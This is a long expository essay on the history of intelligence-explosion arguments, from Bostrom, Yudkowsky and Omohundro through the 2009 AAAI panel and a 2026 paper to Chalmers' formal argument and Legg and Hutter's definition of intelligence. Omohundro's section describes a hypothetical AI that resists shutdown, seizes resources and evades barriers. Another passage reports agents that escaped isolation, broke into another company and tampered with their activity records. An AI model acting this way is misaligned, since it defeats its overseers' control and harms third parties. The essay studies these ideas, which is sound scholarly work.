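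Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence with great care but as soon as possible, because he thought it could protect people from other dangers, especially nanotechnology. Suppose that each technology has a 20% chance of destroying humanity. If nanotechnology comes first, people must survive both, and the total risk is 36%. If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, the risk stays at 20%. But if hurrying raises the risk from superintelligence to 40%, waiting would have been safer. Bostrom's argument gives no way to choose between speed and care when they conflict.

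### Yudkowsky on power

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes the consequences of both success and failure as "arbitrarily large". Yudkowsky expected an AI to redesign itself, rapidly become superintelligent, and then develop nanotechnology that would give it nearly absolute physical power. He assumed this partly out of caution. He explained that a company planning a toll bridge's finances should assume half as many drivers as it expects, while the engineer should assume ten times as many. Designers of a friendly AI should likewise plan for the fastest and most powerful one. But he also thought the rapid scenario was the most likely. His prediction that the AI would gain such power depends on how fast it could improve itself and on whether nanotechnology is feasible, neither of which he could observe.

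Sceptics imagined an AI that, when asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, then an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, turns the solar system into computers and kills everyone in the process. Yudkowsky pointed out that the story is alarming only because everyone who hears it knows that this would be wrong. An AI that fully understood what people draw on to make that judgement might not need a long list of prohibitions. But understanding is not enough, since a swindler can understand honesty without being honest. Yudkowsky therefore treated building an AI that *wants* to learn what is friendly as a separate problem, and as the one unique to his subject.

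Yudkowsky's best argument about the power of intelligence appears in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a book chapter he first circulated as a draft (Yudkowsky, 2006). He argued that the right comparison is between people and other animals, and that the whole range of human ability is a small dot on that scale. People instead think of the difference between Einstein and an ordinary person, notice that professors are often poor, and conclude that intelligence is no match for money or guns. He answered that human intelligence produced both. He also counted social skill as part of intelligence, because it "resides in the brain, not the liver".

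Yudkowsky admitted that scholars did not agree on what intelligence is, but thought nobody could doubt the power of whatever took people to the moon. That is fair, but the comparison with mice leaves uncertain how much of our power comes from individual brains. People invented the gun after thousands of generations of talking, copying and trading, with brains much like those of their ancestors, and a child left alone in a forest would not grow up to invent it. So the comparison shows what our species can do with its kind of brain and a great deal of time. Writers have argued since 2012 over how much power a more intelligent machine would gain by itself.

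Yudkowsky is also the writer who least deserves the charge of never explaining intelligence. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), which appeared in print in 2007, gives a very long account of it. It describes general intelligence as many specialised processes working together on five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Very roughly, concepts draw on the senses, thoughts combine concepts, and deliberation is a train of thoughts directed at a problem. The 2007 version also discusses the advantages a machine might have over an evolved mind, particularly in improving itself.

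Yudkowsky soon became less satisfied with his account of intelligence. In 2006 he told a mailing list that it was still a decent hypothesis about how *human* intelligence evolved, and in *My Naturalistic Awakening* he recalled that he had mistakenly thought he was writing about AI. The account also described the parts of intelligence at length but gave no way to measure it, so he had not shown how to tell whether one step of an intelligence explosion was as large as the step before.

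### Omohundro's chess robot

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings the next year, argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. The argument did not need a measure of intelligence. By "drives" Omohundro meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. An earlier paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), had named four: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

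Omohundro (2009) illustrates the argument with a robot whose only goal is to play chess, in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk he gave in March 2008. He defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. Learning faster would make the robot play better from then on, so it has a reason to improve itself. A careless change might give it a goal other than chess, so it also has a reason to study itself first and to make its goals explicit.

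The robot also has a reason to make its preferences consistent. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If he pays $50 for each move to a city he likes better, he is soon back where he started and $150 poorer. According to a theorem of economics, a system can avoid all such losses only by acting as though it gave every outcome a value, weighted each value by the outcome's probability, and chose the action with the highest total. Omohundro called the list of values a utility function and argued that the robot would protect it, for much the same reason that Bostrom's friend refuses the pill. He mentioned a few exceptions, such as a system that adds revenge to its values so that enemies will believe its threats.

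A chess-playing robot can't play if it is switched off, so it will try to prevent that. It will also try to get more space, time, energy and matter, regardless of who is harmed, because these are useful for almost any goal. It will behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

This argument connects intelligence with bad behaviour without assuming a malicious machine or requiring an agreed scale of intelligence. But the definition alone does not produce the drives. Deep Blue chose the moves most likely to win, yet it never resisted being unplugged, because it considered only positions on a chessboard. For the drives to appear, the robot's model of the world must also include its off switch, and its goal must cover games it has not begun. Omohundro allowed for this by referring to "sufficiently powerful" systems.

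Omohundro thought it hopeless to forbid a machine to improve itself, since it would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. If its programmers made it unwilling to edit its own code, it could write a second program to do the work. This argument is convincing for narrow rules, which people evade in the same way, but less so for a machine that cares about the purpose of the rule, and he himself hoped that designers would build human values into their systems. The drives he described also don't give a machine the ability to act on them, so a chess robot may want more electricity but be unable to leave its table to get it.

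### "If and then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to this way of writing about the future. *If and Then* (2007), his criticism of speculative ethics in nanotechnology, describes a common kind of sentence that begins with something that might become possible and ends by treating its consequences as something we must deal with now. The reader then forgets the "if". Nordmann thought that people have a limited supply of ethical concern, and that directing it at remote possibilities leaves less for present technologies.

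That describes a bad habit well, but people can also prepare for something without assuming it will happen, as they do when they insure their houses against fire. Bostrom similarly wrote that the consequences of superintelligence deserve serious thought even if it is unlikely to arrive soon. Yudkowsky made the point with numbers, comparing a traffic-control AI on which a few million lives depend to one that could affect billions. If six billion lives are at stake, even a 0.1% chance of the second AI counts for as much as six million lives. He said he did not strictly believe in such calculations but thought the general point valid.

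The weakness of this argument is that nobody had calculated the 0.1%. If the true figure is one in a billion, the same calculation gives six lives, and the traffic deserves nearly all the attention. Nordmann was therefore right to ask for evidence about the "if", and little existed in 2007.

### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. He co-chaired it with Bart Selman. AAAI lists 25 members, including the two chairs, Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. The panel's terms of reference mention Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity by name, but neither man was a member. The members discussed the subject by email and telephone for months, and many of them met at Asilomar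 in California in February 2009.

The interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) states that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group that had studied these questions suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Even so, the members agreed that more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable.

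The interim report doesn't give the explanation that it recommends sharing. It comes closest when it remarks that AI researchers themselves found progress somewhat disappointing. Some panel members also wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish its possible forms. This fits poorly with the panel's confidence. The panel could consider an intelligence explosion unlikely under every reasonable definition, but it would have to go through the definitions to show this.

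A second group did better by warning of a nearer danger, that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to make malicious software that studies people and then secretly acts against them. The group advised starting work on defences before there was evidence of such attacks. Its argument was sensible, though it was the "if and then" kind that Nordmann disliked.

The mood changed within about five years. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had thought the warnings, which came from outside the field, were too alarmist. Since then, computers had begun to see and hear. They did so using neural networks whose main ideas dated from the 1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman counted this as support for Moravec's view that a lack of computing power had held AI back. He admitted that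 many researchers had given up on neural networks and that the field had not foreseen the advance. More of his colleagues now thought human-level AI was approaching, but they did not agree on what to do about it.

The panel's influence lasted longer than its conclusion. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traced a century-long project to continue examining AI's effects back to the panel. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with another 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, introduced the subject by reporting that many in the field expected AI to outdo every earlier technological revolution because it would automate AI research itself.

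### The list of 2026

Two members of the panel, Horvitz and Sheila McIlraith, co-wrote a September 2026 paper that takes the intelligence explosion very seriously. Their 20 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of neural networks, and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), defines the explosion as an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Like Good's in 1962, this definition is based on the speed of progress, so it does not need a scale of intelligence.

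They still need a way to recognise it. In an endnote they call a precise working definition "tricky" and leave it for later, so the task some panel members recommended in 2009 remained undone. Their mathematical model uses a single number for the quality of AI software. They find it frustrating that nobody knows how to weigh a system that does the old tasks more cheaply against one that can do new tasks when setting this number.

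Like Solomonoff in 1985, they count researchers rather than measure intelligence. OpenAI alone could generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in a day. AI systems working on research tasks for up to eight hours had produced about 500,000 tokens each. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and they allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. The calculation assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's systems. It doesn't estimate how much these researchers would discover.

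The entries on the old lists have fared as follows.

| Benefit or danger | Earlier lists | Link from intelligence to | In the 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cures for disease | Kurzweil, Bostrom | solving problems | yes |
| Manufacturing atom by atom | Kurzweil, Bostrom | solving problems | yes, as a possibility |
| Moving minds into computers | Moravec, Kurzweil, Bostrom | solving problems | no |
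| Better moral judgement than ours | Bostrom | good aims | no |
| Machines with harmful aims taking control | Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Omohundro | power and bad aims | yes, with actual incidents |
| A few people using machines to rule the rest | Bostrom | power | yes, at length |
| Weapons that copy themselves | Joy, Kurzweil | solving problems, for the designer | yes, as viruses |

Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents were each supposed to complete computer hacking tests in isolation. Instead, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident fits well with Omohundro's prediction that even a chess robot would work around barriers and break into other machines, and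 it happened without a superintelligence. It does not show the agents resisting shutdown or gathering resources for their own sake, so it supports only some of the drives Omohundro described.

Bostrom's paper gave only a sentence or two to the danger from a few ambitious people, but it is now one of three main risks. Chan and colleagues argue that courts, parliaments and rival states can restrain someone only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. A government that automates its offices would also need fewer people to cooperate with it, and people who refuse to cooperate have stopped many would-be dictators. This second argument supports the link to power even if no machine is much cleverer than a competent official.

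The paper also improves on the early lists by considering how quickly each benefit or danger would arrive. An AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. If designing a vaccine takes a year and producing and distributing it takes another, a machine that designs it in a day only halves the wait. The dangers of an AI can therefore arrive before its benefits.

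On the other hand, the authors leave out the earlier hopes of ending ageing, reviving frozen bodies and copying minds. They were writing for policymakers, who might have been put off by talk of frozen bodies, so the omission doesn't show that anyone has refuted these hopes. They mention direct links between brains and computers only in an endnote, and call them speculative. They are also more willing than Kurzweil or Bostrom to doubt that greater intelligence would solve problems, and concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulations take time.

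### The forecast dates

Several of these writers also said when to expect the change.

| Forecaster | Forecast | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | an ultraintelligent machine in 1978 | wrong |
| Good, 1965 | the same, probably before 2001 | wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | still open |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | superhuman intelligence within five years, if he had hardware equal to a brain and a Manhattan Project | never tested |
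| Kurzweil, 2001 | the computing power of a brain for $1,000 around 2023 | too early |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | the singularity in the 2040s | still open |

Kurzweil's miss was small. In 2023 a graphics card costing about $1,000 did perhaps a tenth of the 10^16 operations per second he attributed to the brain, or less, depending on how one counts. A tenfold shortfall is a delay of three or four years on his own curve. Yudkowsky never got his Manhattan Project, but Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are now spending a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. That spending has produced machines that do much of the work of AI research, though Yudkowsky had claimed he could get further with less.

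Vinge's forecast looks best, partly because a 25-year range is more likely to be right than a single date. According to Chan and colleagues, AI had not yet raised research productivity enough to set off an intelligence explosion by September 2026, but was probably getting close. The share of research and development work that Anthropic's systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Recent trends suggest that AI systems will complete research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028, though extrapolating from trends is no more reliable now than when Kurzweil did it.

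Even in 2030, people may disagree about whether Vinge was right. Chan and colleagues expect that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general. They also report that GPT-6, one of OpenAI's most capable models, failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. GPT-6 therefore doesn't meet Good's standard, which requires a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity. Vinge required only "superhuman intelligence", and someone who cares mainly about mathematics could argue that he has already been proved right.

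## Chalmers' reconstruction of the argument, 2010

People can disagree about whether superhuman intelligence has arrived because nobody has fixed a threshold for it. Chalmers tried to supply thresholds, and to set out the argument for an intelligence explosion so that anyone who rejected it would have to say which step was wrong. Chalmers calls a machine AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. It is AI++ if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

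1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he was much more cautious about dates than Vinge or Kurzweil. He thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

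Every premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". Chalmers defines a defeater as something that stops people or machines from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems. If anything that could prevent a singularity counted as a defeater, the argument would be trivial. A nuclear war would be a defeater, and so would a decision to stop building such systems. If machines turned out to be unable to design better machines, that would not be a defeater, and the argument would be wrong.

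In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published the paper, devoted two issues to 26 commentaries on it. In his reply, Chalmers counted about fifteen that favoured the idea or discussed it sympathetically, including Hutter's, and about ten that were sceptical.

### Reaching and passing the human level

Chalmers gave two arguments that there will be AI. One is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and the emulation would be AI. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior.

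Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that no ordinary computer program can do what human minds do. Chalmers replied that the machine need not be an ordinary computer. If the brain exploits some unusual quantum process, as Penrose believes, engineers could build a machine that exploits it too. In *Introduction*, a survey of the commentaries, guest editor Awret (2012) reports that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield also denied that the brain works by computation. Chalmers' reply applies to her as well.

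Searle had objected that a perfect simulation of a mind might understand nothing. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. This is reasonable if we want to know how intelligent machines would affect the world, since a cure for malaria works whether or not its inventor was conscious. But this measure leaves out Good's worry about a world of machines with nobody there to take an interest in it.

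The other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, pointed out that our own existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because anyone who can ask the question lives where evolution succeeded. Even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 of the planets that have life, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. Signs of intelligence in animals only distantly related to us, such as octopuses, are better evidence, though octopuses did not reach the human level.

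Copying evolution's method would also take an enormous amount of computing. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating the neurons of all animals over a billion years would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second to finish within one year. The fastest computer of the time managed 10^16. Computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years, and at that rate they would need a century just to reach the bottom of the range. Engineers could skip much of the work, because evolution was not directed at intelligence and mostly produced other traits, such as resistance to parasites. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would save 5 orders of magnitude or 25.

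In his reply, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mostly on the argument from emulation. This creates a problem for the next premise, that AI will soon lead to AI+. He based that premise on the claim that people will create AI by an *extendible method*, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it is not an extendible method, because people cannot easily improve it to get more intelligent children. Emulation is not clearly extendible either, since beyond a certain point, copying a brain more exactly does not make the copy more intelligent. Chalmers saw this, and suggested that researchers could run emulated brains on faster hardware, or experiment on them, until they found an extendible method. That is plausible, but it means that his best argument for AI supports AI+ only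 indirectly.

Engineers instead used machine learning, which Chalmers had also mentioned. He predicted that people who reached AI that way would soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning. Companies have since done both, so the premise looks more plausible for machine learning than for emulation.

The definitions also leave a gap between AI and AI+. AI has to match only an average person, while AI+ has to surpass the most intelligent one, so a slight improvement on AI is not necessarily AI+. Chalmers wrote in his reply that a small amount of extendibility is enough. This is true only if the range of human ability is narrow, as Yudkowsky had argued it is.

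Drew McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, argues mathematically that there are no extendible methods unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that computers can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions they can efficiently check, and most computer scientists believe it is false. But Chalmers' argument needs machines to think much better than people, not to solve the hardest of these problems efficiently. People think much better than mice even though they cannot solve those problems efficiently.

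### From one generation to the next

The premise that leads from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument, which Chalmers wrote as a mathematical induction. An induction proves that a claim holds for the first case in a series, and that whenever it holds for one case it holds for the next. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and let δ be the amount by which it is more intelligent than its creator. If every machine that surpasses its creator by at least δ can and does create a successor that surpasses it by at least δ, the series continues forever. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as some fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its creator, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as a human.

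According to Chalmers' reply, McDermott (2012), in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, objected that a series of exponentially smaller increases approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that by his definition every increase is at least δ, so the increases cannot shrink toward zero. This is logically correct, but the definition does not guarantee that any machine can make increases that large, and McDermott's objection can be restated as a doubt about whether machines can.

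Chalmers considered the most crucial assumption in the argument to be the *proportionality thesis*, which says that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He gave an example of how it might fail. Beyond some point, a 10% increase in intelligence might make possible only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would still design one more intelligent than itself, but the gains would multiply to 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 and onwards, which never exceeds about 1.21, or 21% above the starting level.

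If the gains shrink slowly enough, intelligence can also grow without limit, yet too slowly for anyone to call it an explosion. The table compares three series that start at 1.

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 50 | After 100 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 117 | 13,800 | no limit |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, 2% … | 1.33 | 1.56 | 1.67 | no limit |
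| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 | never above 1.22 |

In the middle series, intelligence takes more than 600 generations to double. Showing that machines can keep improving forever would therefore not be enough to show that they will reach AI++ within decades.

Chalmers weakened the thesis to make it easier to accept. It has to hold only for one type of system that people can build, and perhaps only for a hundred or so generations. It could therefore fail for brains or for infinitely intelligent machines and still hold over the range that matters.

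Chalmers' positive evidence is weaker. He observed that relatively small differences in ability among people seem to make large differences to what they design. His example is Turing, who designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. But Turing's computer was far less intelligent than Turing, so the example does not show that better designers make proportionately more intelligent machines. It also assumes that the difference between Turing and an average person is small, and showing this would require the kind of scale that is in dispute.

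In his reply, Chalmers took seriously a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley, who had noticed that the same reasoning seems to apply to teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a teacher who surpassed all others could train still better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. People have been training teachers for thousands of years without one. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the pupils' brains may limit what any teacher can achieve. Machine design may escape this limit, because a designer can increase the capacity of the machines. But Good's wording does not show this, since it works equally well for teachers.

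Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought his argument's success might depend largely on it. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander may have come closest. Awret reports Aleksander's view that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the ability to design. Aleksander also thought that designing a machine more intelligent than ourselves would require complete knowledge of our own minds. Chalmers answered that machine learning might reach intelligence by a route quite different from ours, and the success of neural networks supports him on that point. The philosopher David Thorstad later examined the case for the proportionality thesis in more detail and found it weak, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper.

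### Changing the scale

Chalmers saw that his induction, too, depends on the choice of scale. If people score 2 on some test of intelligence and successive machines score 4, 8, 16 and 32, each gain is 100%. On a logarithmic scale to base 2, the same scores become 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the gains fall from 100% to 50%, 33% and 25%, which looks like diminishing returns. Reaching 100 times the human score takes seven machines on the original scale and 99 on the logarithmic one.

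Chalmers concluded that almost any measure on which his argument succeeds can be rescaled so that the argument fails. He therefore restricted the argument to measures that match our intuitions about intelligence well enough for the conclusion to mean, as it seems to, that there will be machines far more intelligent than people.

This restriction rules out some measures. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued in his commentary that no ordinary computer can create a system in a higher class of computing power, meaning one that can compute things ordinary computers cannot. He concluded that AI++ is out of reach. Chalmers answered that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class. If so, these classes do not measure what people mean by intelligence.

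But we can't choose between the two scales in the example by intuition, because we can mostly intuit only which of two systems is more intelligent, not by how much. The comparison with a mouse helps a little, since it replaces the number 100 with the gap between a mouse and a person, which everyone agrees is large. We still have to decide when the gap between a person and a machine is equally large.

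Hanson (2012), in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict*, asked what Chalmers meant by "as far beyond". He argued that for many mental tasks our civilisation is already as far beyond our ancestors of 100,000 years ago as they were beyond a mouse. In case Chalmers meant individuals, Hanson noted that average IQ scores were rising by three points a decade. If growth sped up again, as it did with farming and industry, a few centuries of such gains might be enough to get that far even without an intelligence explosion. He therefore found Chalmers' conclusion true but too weak to be interesting.

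Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the time limit. At three points a decade, IQ scores would rise by 90 points in 300 years, which Chalmers counted as AI+ at most, and he saw no reason to expect the enormous acceleration that AI++ would require. This is a good answer about individuals, but the two men measured the growth of civilisations differently. Hanson thought a civilisation's total capacity matters most for curing diseases and ending poverty, and by that measure much of the growth has already happened.

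### The explosion without intelligence

Because many people doubt that intelligence is a single thing, Chalmers restated the argument without relying on that idea. He replaced intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is a self-amplifying capacity, and H is some capacity that we care about, such as the ability to do science, make peace or build weapons. If people can create systems with more G than they have, and if enough G always brings more H, then both G and H will explode.

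To make this exact, he defines two ways one quantity can track another. G *strictly tracks* H if, whenever one system has more G than another, its H is greater by at least the same factor. For example, a system with three times as much G must have at least three times as much H. G *loosely tracks* H if, for every level of H, there is some level of G such that every system with more G than that exceeds that level of H. Loose tracking does not limit how much extra G this takes.

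He also writes G′ for a system's ability to create systems with G, measured by the highest G it can give a system. G is then self-amplifying, starting from us, if we can create something with more G than we have and G strictly tracks G′ in the systems that follow. This is the proportionality thesis with G in place of intelligence.

Chalmers suggests programming ability as a candidate for G. Suppose people have a programming skill of 1 and the best programmer they can build has a skill of 1.5. That machine has 1.5 times our skill, so by strict tracking it can build a machine with at least 1.5 times the skill of the best we can build, giving the new machine a skill of at least 2.25. The next has at least 3.375, and the twelfth passes 100.

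Now let H be scientific skill, also set at 1 for people, and suppose that each tenfold increase in programming skill adds one point to it. Scientific skill can then eventually reach any level, so it loosely tracks programming skill and the argument holds. But scientific skill reaches 100 only when programming skill reaches 10^99, which takes 563 generations instead of twelve. The conclusion that H will explode is correct but might be of no practical interest.

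Social skill might not follow programming skill even loosely. Suppose that social skill rises to 1.5 when programming skill is 2, to 1.75 when programming skill is 4, and to 1.875 when programming skill is 8. If this pattern continued, social skill would never reach 2, and a long series of machines would produce superb programmers that were less than twice as good as people at settling a quarrel.

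Chalmers' version of the argument requires only one ability that amplifies itself, so critics can no longer dismiss it by saying that intelligence does not exist or is really many things. It also divides a vague dispute into several questions that people can investigate separately. Programming was a sensible candidate for the self-amplifying ability, since AI systems now write much of the code for their successors, though building a better AI also takes ideas, experiments and a great deal of computing.

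However, G raises the problem of scale again. Chalmers says that a measure of a capacity has to put systems in the right order, while strict tracking compares ratios. If order were the only requirement, we could assign numbers to any endless series of improving programmers so that it counted as self-amplifying. Chalmers adds that one might also require the numbers to correspond to degrees of the capacity. This is easier for a specific skill than for intelligence, because we can often measure time or cost, such as how long a system takes to write a certain program. But the claim that G amplifies itself has little content until someone chooses such a measure.

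Dennett (2012), in *The mystery of David Chalmers*, mostly discussed consciousness, but Chalmers reports his one objection on this subject, which is that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so centred on human beings that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers answered that such a measure will at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still be enormously significant. This answer works for H, which we choose because we care about it, but not for G, which has to predict how good a system is at building better systems. A measure designed around human concerns might predict that badly.

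Chalmers made a similar substitution when he answered Greenfield, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn. Greenfield thought that accounts of intelligence as information processing leave out understanding, Heylighen thought they leave out the body, and Nunn thought they leave out culture. Chalmers replied that the argument still holds if "understanding" replaces "intelligence", and that engineers can give a machine a body and a society of other machines to live in. The substitution preserves the argument's form, but each new quality needs its own evidence that having more of it makes a system better at creating it. Having a lot of understanding does not obviously help anyone build a machine that understands.

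### What could stop it

An explosion in something we care about requires a self-amplifying capacity, a correlation between that capacity and others, and systems that use their abilities. Chalmers calls the obstacles to these three requirements structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles, respectively.

Structural obstacles would mean that no capacity can amplify itself. Human beings might be close to the upper limit of intelligence, or unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains might diminish. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the limit, and he regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious of these obstacles. He also considered whether improvement by small steps might get stuck, as a walker who only goes uphill gets stuck on top of a small hill. He answered that designers can spot a better design that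 is very different from the current one and move straight to it. People sometimes do this, as when engineers replaced propellers with jet engines, but they have to be able to spot the better design first.

Chalmers also answered McDermott, who doubted that AI++ was possible but allowed that there might be hundreds of AI+ systems. Chalmers asked him to imagine a being that achieved in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. It would work about 158 million times as fast as they did, and Chalmers thought it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. Such a being would certainly change the world, but it would not show that the proportionality thesis is true. It would result from a speed explosion and a great many copies, and in 2010 Chalmers had stipulated that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence.

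Correlation obstacles arise if increases in G, the capacity that explodes, do not bring increases in any other capacity, H. Chalmers gave two reasons to hope that they would not arise. First, G and H need to correlate in only one type of system, because people could choose to build that type. Second, it is enough for G to correlate with the ability to create systems that have H. The engineers who built Deep Blue could not have beaten Kasparov at chess, but they could build a machine that did. Chalmers thought that a brilliant designer could likewise be good at creating happy systems without being happy.

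The correlation is likely to be stronger for skills with clear results, such as proving theorems, than for wisdom. Deep Blue's engineers knew they had succeeded when their machine won. A designer who wants to create a wise or happy machine has no such test, and may produce one that only appears wise. Chalmers called the amount of correlation "a substantive open question" and suspected there would be enough to make an explosion interesting, but he gave no measurements. The very uneven abilities of the AI systems of 2026 suggest that skills are less closely correlated in machines than in people.

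Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters. Some are circumstances, such as a war or a shortage of energy or money, and Chalmers noted that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of some resource. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2012) thought that a disaster was predictable. He argued that if superintelligent beings are likely to exist, they have probably created many simulated worlds, we probably live in one, and its creators will destroy us before we can threaten them. Chalmers replied that such beings would probably run most of their simulations unobserved, with little danger to themselves. He added that such a disaster would not refute his claim, which was only that there will be a singularity if there are no defeaters.

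Other defeaters are motivational, and Chalmers thought these the most likely. People might decide not to create AI+, or governments might forbid it. Machines might likewise see that creating a more intelligent successor was not in their interest. One AI+ that greatly valued creating a better one could be enough to set off the explosion, but only if it came first, because earlier AI+ systems might otherwise restrain it.

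Chalmers once discussed with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, whether the US government would try to prevent AI+. They agreed that it would not, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. This is Vinge's argument from competition, and it has the same weakness, which is that the two governments might agree to inspections.

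## Hutter on what could explode, 2007 to 2012

Chalmers' restated argument does not need a definition of intelligence. Hutter saw this as a drawback, because without a definition we cannot describe the beings an explosion would produce, or tell whether anyone would notice it. He therefore began with a definition he had worked out five years earlier with Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

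### Seventy definitions and one formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, collected 18 definitions from reference works and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The psychologist Edwin Boring had defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure, H. Woodrow as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and Marvin Minsky as the ability to solve hard problems. Legg and Hutter thought many of the definitions meant the same thing in different words. In their view, intelligence belongs to an agent that deals with an environment, helps the agent succeed at some goal, and includes adapting to different goals and environments. They summed this up in one sentence, which defines intelligence as how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments.

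Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out of their definition of intelligence. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. The AI researcher Pei Wang, by contrast, made coping with insufficient knowledge and resources part of his definition. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) groups the two definitions together because both are about adapting to an environment. The rat example is a convincing argument about what "intelligence" ordinarily means, but efficiency matters a great deal to an intelligence explosion because it determines how many artificial researchers a given supply of computers can run.

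Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, then turned their sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = the sum, over every μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives signals and responds with actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment. After each action it returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right.
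- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while almost every random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself.
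- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the total, is the agent's *universal intelligence*.

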